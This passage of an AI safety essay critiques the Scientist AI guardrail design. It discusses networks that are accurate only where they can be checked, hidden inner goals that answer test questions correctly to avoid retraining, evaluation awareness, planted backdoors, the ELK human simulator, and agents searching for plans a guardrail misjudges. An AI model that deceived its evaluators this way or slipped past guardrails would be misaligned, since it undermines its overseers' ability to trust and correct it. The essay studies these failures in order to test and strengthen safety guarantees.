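Discarding networks helps only through the difference in pass rates. In the post's less hopeful case, 1 per cent of networks are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, so selection raises their share to just 2 per cent. With exact checks on small problems, selectively accurate networks pass as often as fully accurate ones, so selection does not change the ratio between them. A reader of the post also pointed out that different training methods may succeed or fail together. If all of a team's networks have the same limit on capacity, discarding one and training another will reproduce the fault.

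A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. This applies to exact answers, which are no longer an independent check once the network has trained on them.

Under the Scientist AI design described in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, developers may choose between saved versions of the Predictor using only measures computed from the fixed dataset. They may not use errors observed after deployment, because that could favour a network that influences events to make its predictions come true. This is a good reason for the rule, but developers who make many choices using the same measures could still end up with a network whose errors occur where those measures don't check.

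### A goal inside the network

Training might produce a network whose internal computation pursues some outcome, although nobody designed it to. Bengio and colleagues call this an inner optimiser. They acknowledge that one could remain in the Predictor's weights, giving mostly coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Answering checkable questions correctly would help it pursue that outcome, since a wrong answer could lead the developers to retrain or replace the network. The 2025 paper describes a related failure, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and safety tests but different behaviour in use.

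Errors with this cause would be spread unevenly over large problems. They might affect only the estimates of harm for one type of action, so the average error could be tiny even on problems too large to compute exactly.

The Predictor keeps no record of earlier questions, which rules out some strategies, such as answering correctly until the thousandth question. But its answers can still depend on the size of the current problem. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite has found that language models can recognise when they are being evaluated, and the benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability in the most advanced models. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who controls a network's training can plant some behaviours that no practical test of its answers will find.

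The best change to the test is to remove the clue. A researcher can do this by picking questions at random from those that people actually ask, after the network has answered them, so that nothing in the input shows which answers she will check. She can also search deliberately for failures. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar searches for dangerous Predictors, and say that finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

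### The human simulator

The closest earlier argument is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and the system chooses actions for which the predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. The system is therefore given a *reporter*, which uses the prediction network's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer.

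Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the network's internal representation of events into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. Both are right whenever people can tell what happened, so they have the same training loss. When the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

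To make the argument precise, they assume that the prediction network and the people both reason by inference in Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The prediction network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have one for where the diamond is. They accept that real networks are messier, but argue that a training method should at least work in this simple case.

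They then try to enlarge the set of cases with known answers by having a human operator tamper with the vault and record what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others would conclude that nothing was wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer would now make mistakes in training. But a reporter that considered all hundred would make no mistakes in training and would still miss an attack that used physics unknown to people.

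AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, which would further extend the set of known answers. Christiano and colleagues object that gradient descent may discover a fact with less computation than the assistants would need to discover and explain it, so people would still be unable to understand some attacks.

Extending exact calculation to larger problems has a similar effect. If researchers raise the limit from 5-node to 25-node graphs, they can detect estimators that fail on graphs of 6 to 25 nodes, but not those that fail only on larger graphs.

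Adding another requirement may not help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the prediction network's internal state, because a pure human simulator's answers might not. But a bad reporter could meet this requirement by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

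The vault differs from an exact check in two ways. First, human labels contain mistakes, and a reporter that imitates people will reproduce them, so the mistakes favour the human simulator. Exact references avoid this problem if the program that computes them is correct. Second, Christiano and colleagues are concerned with cases in which the prediction network has the right answer but the reporter does not give it. A likelihood network with too little capacity never computes the right answer, so there is nothing to extract, and only more computation or a better method would help.

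If a network does represent the right answer internally, researchers could look for evidence in its internals. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether one could detect that a prediction was produced by a different mechanism than the predictions in training, even when it looks just as good. For example, several sensors can agree that a diamond is present because it is really there or because someone has designed a convincing fake.

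The Scientist AI design also partly addresses the human simulator. Its training data distinguish a fact from a record that someone claimed it, so asking whether the diamond is in the room differs from asking what a person would say. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network may have internal beliefs that it cannot put into words. The distinction also does not protect against an estimator that answers the factual question badly only when the problem is large.

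### Checking answers in use

A researcher who checks answers from actual use no longer has to assume that her test problems resemble the real ones. Some answers that are too difficult to check immediately can be checked later, with more time or a larger computer. If 1 per cent of these answers are wrong, the probability that 500 random checks miss every error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. The table gives this probability for other error rates.

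| Share of answers that are wrong | 500 checks | 5,000 checks | 50,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

She should spend most of these checks on the answers she could not check at first. If they make up a tenth of all the answers, 500 checks chosen at random would include about 50 of them. If 1 per cent of that group were wrong, those 50 checks would find no errors about 60 per cent of the time.

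Delayed checks work against all four causes. They reach larger problems than the original test, and their results play no part in training or choosing the network. If the network contains a goal-directed process, the input would not reveal which answers the researcher will pick to check, and the process would have to guess how much computation she will have later. It could still allow for this by staying accurate well past the problem size it expects her to be able to check. For a sum over yes-or-no facts with no helpful structure, a thousand times more computation adds only ten facts, so a limit of 30 would rise to 40.

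The results also need careful handling in the Scientist AI design, which bans choosing between networks by errors observed after deployment. A recomputed posterior depends on the fixed dataset and not on later events, so using it seems compatible with the ban's purpose. But the network's earlier answers may influence which questions people ask next, and therefore which answers the researcher checks.

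A delayed check can also come too late. If the guardrail approves a dangerous action today, finding the error in six months will only prevent the next one. Where the stakes are high enough, people could postpone the action until the slow calculation has finished. Waiting for outcomes is worse, because it would reveal the error only through the harm that the guardrail was meant to prevent. If the guardrail puts the probability of harm at 0.3 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, there is a better than even chance that harm will occur within the first seven such actions.

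Random checks are least useful for errors that are rare but serious. If one answer in a million is wrong and that answer allows a catastrophe, 50,000 checks will probably miss it. Checking every high-stakes answer would be better, but the researcher cannot use the network's own estimate of harm to find those answers, because the error may be that this estimate is too low. She would need a separate criterion, such as whether the action involves dangerous materials or control of important infrastructure.

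Exact computation will never be possible for some instances. Enumeration over 100 densely connected yes-or-no variables would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation as over 40. For many questions in ordinary language, nobody could even list the unobserved facts to sum over. An estimator that is wrong only on such instances would pass every random and delayed check, so a 1 per cent prior probability of having trained one would again stay at 1 per cent. Evidence about these instances has to be indirect, such as whether the estimator's answers satisfy identities that link these instances to smaller ones, or how likely training is to produce such an estimator.

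## How likely training is to produce such an estimator

An estimator that is accurate everywhere and one that is accurate only where people can check it would both pass exact checks, so deciding which is more likely requires an argument about training. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors combine to let serious harm through. This claim is narrower than saying the Predictor will be right about large problems, where they expect a network with limited computation to make mistakes.

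### Hidden instructions cost bits and computation

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues start from the training objective, whose only best solution is the exact posterior. If several answers fitted the objective equally well, a hidden process could choose among them to influence people. This can still happen when a question assumes something impossible. A conditional probability is the probability of two things together divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, both probabilities are zero, so any answer fits. They propose that the guardrail reject such questions.

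The solution is also unique only if the objective covers problems of every size, including those too large for exact checks.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that adding hidden goals to a theory that explains the data lowers its prior probability, because it makes the theory longer. Ten extra bits lower the prior by a factor of 1,024, and a hundred lower it by a factor of about 10³⁰. They expect elaborate goal-directed behaviour to need many more than ten bits.

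This penalty applies to the theories that the network evaluates, not directly to the network's own weights, which are set by gradient descent. Training may also favour simple rules, but that is a further assumption. Even if it does, a selectively accurate network could need only a slightly longer description than a fully accurate one. Suppose a network follows the correct procedure except that, with more than 40 unobserved variables, it answers as if an action had no effect. If this exception takes 20 bits to describe, the penalty is a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

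Limited computation is another obstacle to hidden goals. Planning a takeover would use capacity that the network needs for prediction, so its predictions would get worse somewhere else. This is a reasonable argument that training is unlikely to produce a network that makes long-term plans, but the same limit makes selective accuracy more likely. A network that skips the calculation on large problems can use the computation it saves to be more accurate on small ones.

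The blog post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that consequentialists, systems that choose their outputs for their effects, are more general than collections of rules of thumb, so the model that best predicts the data is likely to be one. A commenter objected that the post's examples assume someone has trapped an existing agent in a box, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. If the post is right, goal-directed predictors become more common as accuracy improves, which would undermine the 2026 argument that accuracy works against hidden goals.

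### Training without feedback from consequences

The 2026 paper requires *consequence-invariant* training, in which the objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions must not reward or penalise a Predictor for the effects of using its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. To illustrate the problem, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to make it come true. A Predictor could benefit from a similar strategy if developers trained it on whether its published forecasts came true, but not if they trained it on a fixed set of past data.

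Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. If a relabelling of possible futures leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, then applying it to the Predictor both before and after a training step must not change the probability of that step.

They illustrate the symmetry with a number that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the Predictor's published forecast whenever that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. If a Predictor has this symmetry and pushes the number to the right at −3, it must push it equally hard to the left at +3. It therefore can't steer the number towards +5, which would require a push to the right at both places. It could still steer the number towards zero, as Bengio and colleagues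 point out.

They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but they do not expect every Predictor to have it during training, because an imperfect Predictor can make lopsided errors. They also acknowledge that it is hard to test from the outside whether a training process meets the requirement.

A network that meets the requirement can still be accurate on small problems and inaccurate on large ones. The number of unobserved variables is part of the question, not an effect of the answer, so the network can learn a different rule for large problems without any feedback about the effects of its answers.

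### The theorem and its proof

The safety theorem concerns a Predictor behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harmful event is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software withholds the answer if release would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold.

A Predictor is *dangerous* if its guarded use over the whole deployment raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. Both log-odds come from the exact posterior. For example, if using the Predictor raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the log-odds rise by 2.3, so the Predictor is dangerous if A_safe is 1.

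Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, each covering a narrow range of the training loss. Two quantities then determine the bound:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band under random initialisation, before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

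probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof adds up, over all bands, the probability that the Predictor is in the band times the share of dangerous Predictors in that band at that point in training. In each band, that share was at most R_shell at the start, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad, so it is now at most C_bad × R_shell. The band probabilities add up to one, so the sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

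If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 50, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 20,000. Training is supposed to move networks from high loss to low loss, which makes accurate Predictors much more common than at the start. Because Predictors are divided into bands by loss, the theorem only has to limit what happens among Predictors with similar loss, not this movement.

The proof is short because it assumes most of what the conclusion needs. Bengio and colleagues assume that C_bad is finite, and argue informally that it is small because no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. They say that nobody has formally shown that R_shell is small for specific scenarios, and that neither number can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions,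 not an absolute guarantee.

The wider safety argument also assumes that guarded use of the exact posterior would be safe. Making each release safe does not guarantee this. If a thousand releases each add 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects add up, a 0.1 per cent probability of harm becomes 96 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so guarded use of the Predictor becomes as safe as guarded use of the posterior. But they assume convergence only in probability over the questions people ask, and they acknowledge that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. Those rare questions could include large problems.

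### One rule can cause ten thousand errors

Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that goal-directed predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. The 2026 paper gives a sense of scale with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages per user, which makes 10,000 errors. If each error occurs in 1 per cent of the Predictors in a loss band, independently of the others, the share that make all of them is

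0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1 per cent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

An appendix supports the same intuition with geometry. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow of fixed length in a space with roughly one dimension per question. Suppose the space has a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them matter for the harmful event. If the arrow points in a random direction, those 10,000 dimensions contain on average 1 per cent of its squared length. Under the appendix's formula, the probability that they contain 2 per cent or more is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful errors may not be this rare if they lie along directions in which many Predictors can vary without much change in loss.

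Selective accuracy could create such a direction. All of a network's answers come from the same weights, so a single rule can change thousands of them together. Suppose one Predictor in a million reports no added harm whenever a problem is large, and the chatbot's 10,000 critical messages all count as large. In the other Predictors, errors on these messages are independent, and each has a probability of 0.01. Each error is then about 1 per cent likely overall, but one Predictor in a million makes all 10,000. The frequency of single errors is therefore weak evidence of how often they all occur together.

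*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates the ambiguity with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, the training examples fit "safe" and "saferous" equally well. The condition could be that the problem is small enough to check. The example does not show which of the two training is more likely to produce. A preference for short descriptions would favour "safe", but perhaps by only a few bits.

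The theorem still holds despite this objection, because R_shell is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, including any that follow a single rule. But the objection removes the main reason to think that share is astronomically small. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 1,000, the bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor is 0.1 per cent, which may be too high if the harm would be catastrophic.

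### When wrong answers become harmful

The rule would also have to cause harm, which requires the Predictor to be wrong in the same direction again and again. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps that the guardrail ought to block, and the Predictor's errors on them are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The guardrail would let every step through with probability about 10⁻³⁰.

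The guardrail's design makes one such pattern easy to produce. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if an answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. A network that cannot compute the effect of releasing the answer may give nearly the same probability for both. The guardrail would then release the answer because the estimated added risk is close to zero.

LawZero gives the example of someone who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the software withholds it. The chemistry might be a fairly small problem, but the effect of releasing the answer depends on many unobserved facts about the person asking and the materials available. A Predictor that was accurate about the chemistry but could not estimate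 the effect of release would give the person the answer, even if it had no hidden goal.

Such a Predictor could meet the theorem's definition of dangerous, which depends on the outcome, not the cause. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but mistakes that share a cause, such as too little computation, can all err in the same direction. An estimate of R_shell would have to include them.

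| Errors on large problems | Effect on the guardrail | What would produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm is too high or too low at random | Blocks some safe actions and allows some harmful ones | Limited capacity |
| Added harm is usually too high | Blocks too much, which users would probably notice | Limited capacity or excessive caution |
| Added harm is always near zero | Allows almost everything | Limited capacity or a short rule |
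| Added harm is too low only for actions that serve one outcome | Allows one harmful plan | A detailed rule or an internal goal |

The argument that training will rarely produce such an estimator is strongest for the last row, because a detailed rule takes many bits to specify and an internal goal takes computation. It is weakest for estimates that are always near zero. The software could reduce that risk by withholding answers when the harm question is larger than any the Predictor has passed exact checks on, but this would make it less useful.

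Random errors can also become dangerous if the guardrail supervises an AI agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 100, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. Because the agent searches for these errors, the Predictor's errors don't have to be coordinated to cause harm. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial questions and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor outside its scope.

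### Measuring the loss on large problems

Another reply is that training should correct errors about harm. Bengio and colleagues require the objective to give at least a fixed share of its weight to questions about the harmful event, so a Predictor that gets them wrong has a higher loss. But few of those questions may be large. If 5 per cent of training questions are about harm and one in 1,000 of those is large, a Predictor that gets all the large ones wrong is wrong on only one training question in 20,000. Developers would also need to set a minimum share for large questions about harm.

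They would also need a way to measure the error. The 2026 paper defines the objective as a loss that is zero only for the exact posterior, but it describes that posterior as generally intractable. Trajectory balance needs only known rewards, not the exact posterior, but it still misses errors on unsampled trajectories.

Questions about harm in ordinary language may have no known reward to compare the Predictor's answers with. The objective can then test only whether those answers are consistent with one another and with the data. A Predictor could report no added harm on every large problem and be perfectly consistent on those problems. Its errors would show up only if training also compared large problems with smaller ones whose answers are known.

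If the measured loss does not cover large problems, C_bad could be enormous even though training gets no signal about consequences. Suppose that, in a band of Predictors with the same true loss, one in a million errs only on the unmeasured problems, and the rest also err elsewhere. Training corrects the errors it can measure, which moves the other Predictors to bands with lower loss. Nearly all the Predictors left in the original band err only on the unmeasured problems, so the share of such Predictors has grown almost a millionfold.

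If 1 per cent of these selectively wrong Predictors are dangerous, about 1 per cent of the trained Predictors in the band are dangerous too. We would then have to argue that dangerous errors are rare among Predictors that are wrong on large problems, because the initial rarity of such errors among all Predictors would offer almost no protection.

### Searching for dangerous Predictors

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, again describe consequence-invariant training and place the Predictor inside a larger system with independent verification, monitoring and human approval. Those layers would help if the theorem's premises were false, but the article does not test the premises.

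The 2026 paper proposes a way to test them. Researchers would measure the loss of many randomly initialised and many trained Predictors, then search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, especially the bands where training usually ends up. Finding many in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

Even with a perfect test for dangerousness, researchers would need about three million training runs, all with safe results, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one trained Predictor in a million is dangerous. R_shell is even harder to estimate, because it concerns Predictors before training and a random network almost never has a low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest using statistical physics methods for estimating how many states have a given energy, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to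 gradient descent.

They also suggest a test related to C_bad. Among Predictors with similar loss, researchers would check whether information available to training, such as gradients or the remaining errors, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

Small worlds with exact posteriors would make these tests much easier. A researcher could build a world with 12 unobserved yes-or-no facts, which have 4,096 combinations, and specify a harmful event that the Predictor's released answers can influence. She would train 1,000 small Predictors using only questions with up to eight unobserved facts, and treat questions with nine to 12 as if they were too large to check. She could still compute the exact answers to these larger questions, so she would know each Predictor's true loss and exactly how much its guarded use raises the log-odds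 of harm.

She could then count the dangerous Predictors in each band and use the Langevin method to estimate how common they were before training. Dividing the dangerous share after training by the share before it estimates how much training has increased the danger within that band. She could also test for coordination directly. If the harmful event requires ten errors and each occurs in 10 per cent of the Predictors, then one Predictor in ten billion would make all ten if the errors were independent. Finding even one among 1,000 would be strong evidence that the errors have a common cause.

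Repeating the experiment with larger networks would show whether limited capacity caused the errors, and adding large problems to the training data would show whether better coverage removes them. The researcher could also plant the rule "if the problem is large, report no added harm" in some of the networks and see whether a separate team can identify those networks without access to the exact answers. If the team misses most of them, finding no such rule in a full-sized Predictor is weak evidence that it is safe.

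Experiments in a small world could show that coordinated errors arise easily, but a low rate there would not establish a low rate in a full-sized Predictor. The larger network would answer far more kinds of question and reach the limit of its capacity at a different problem size.
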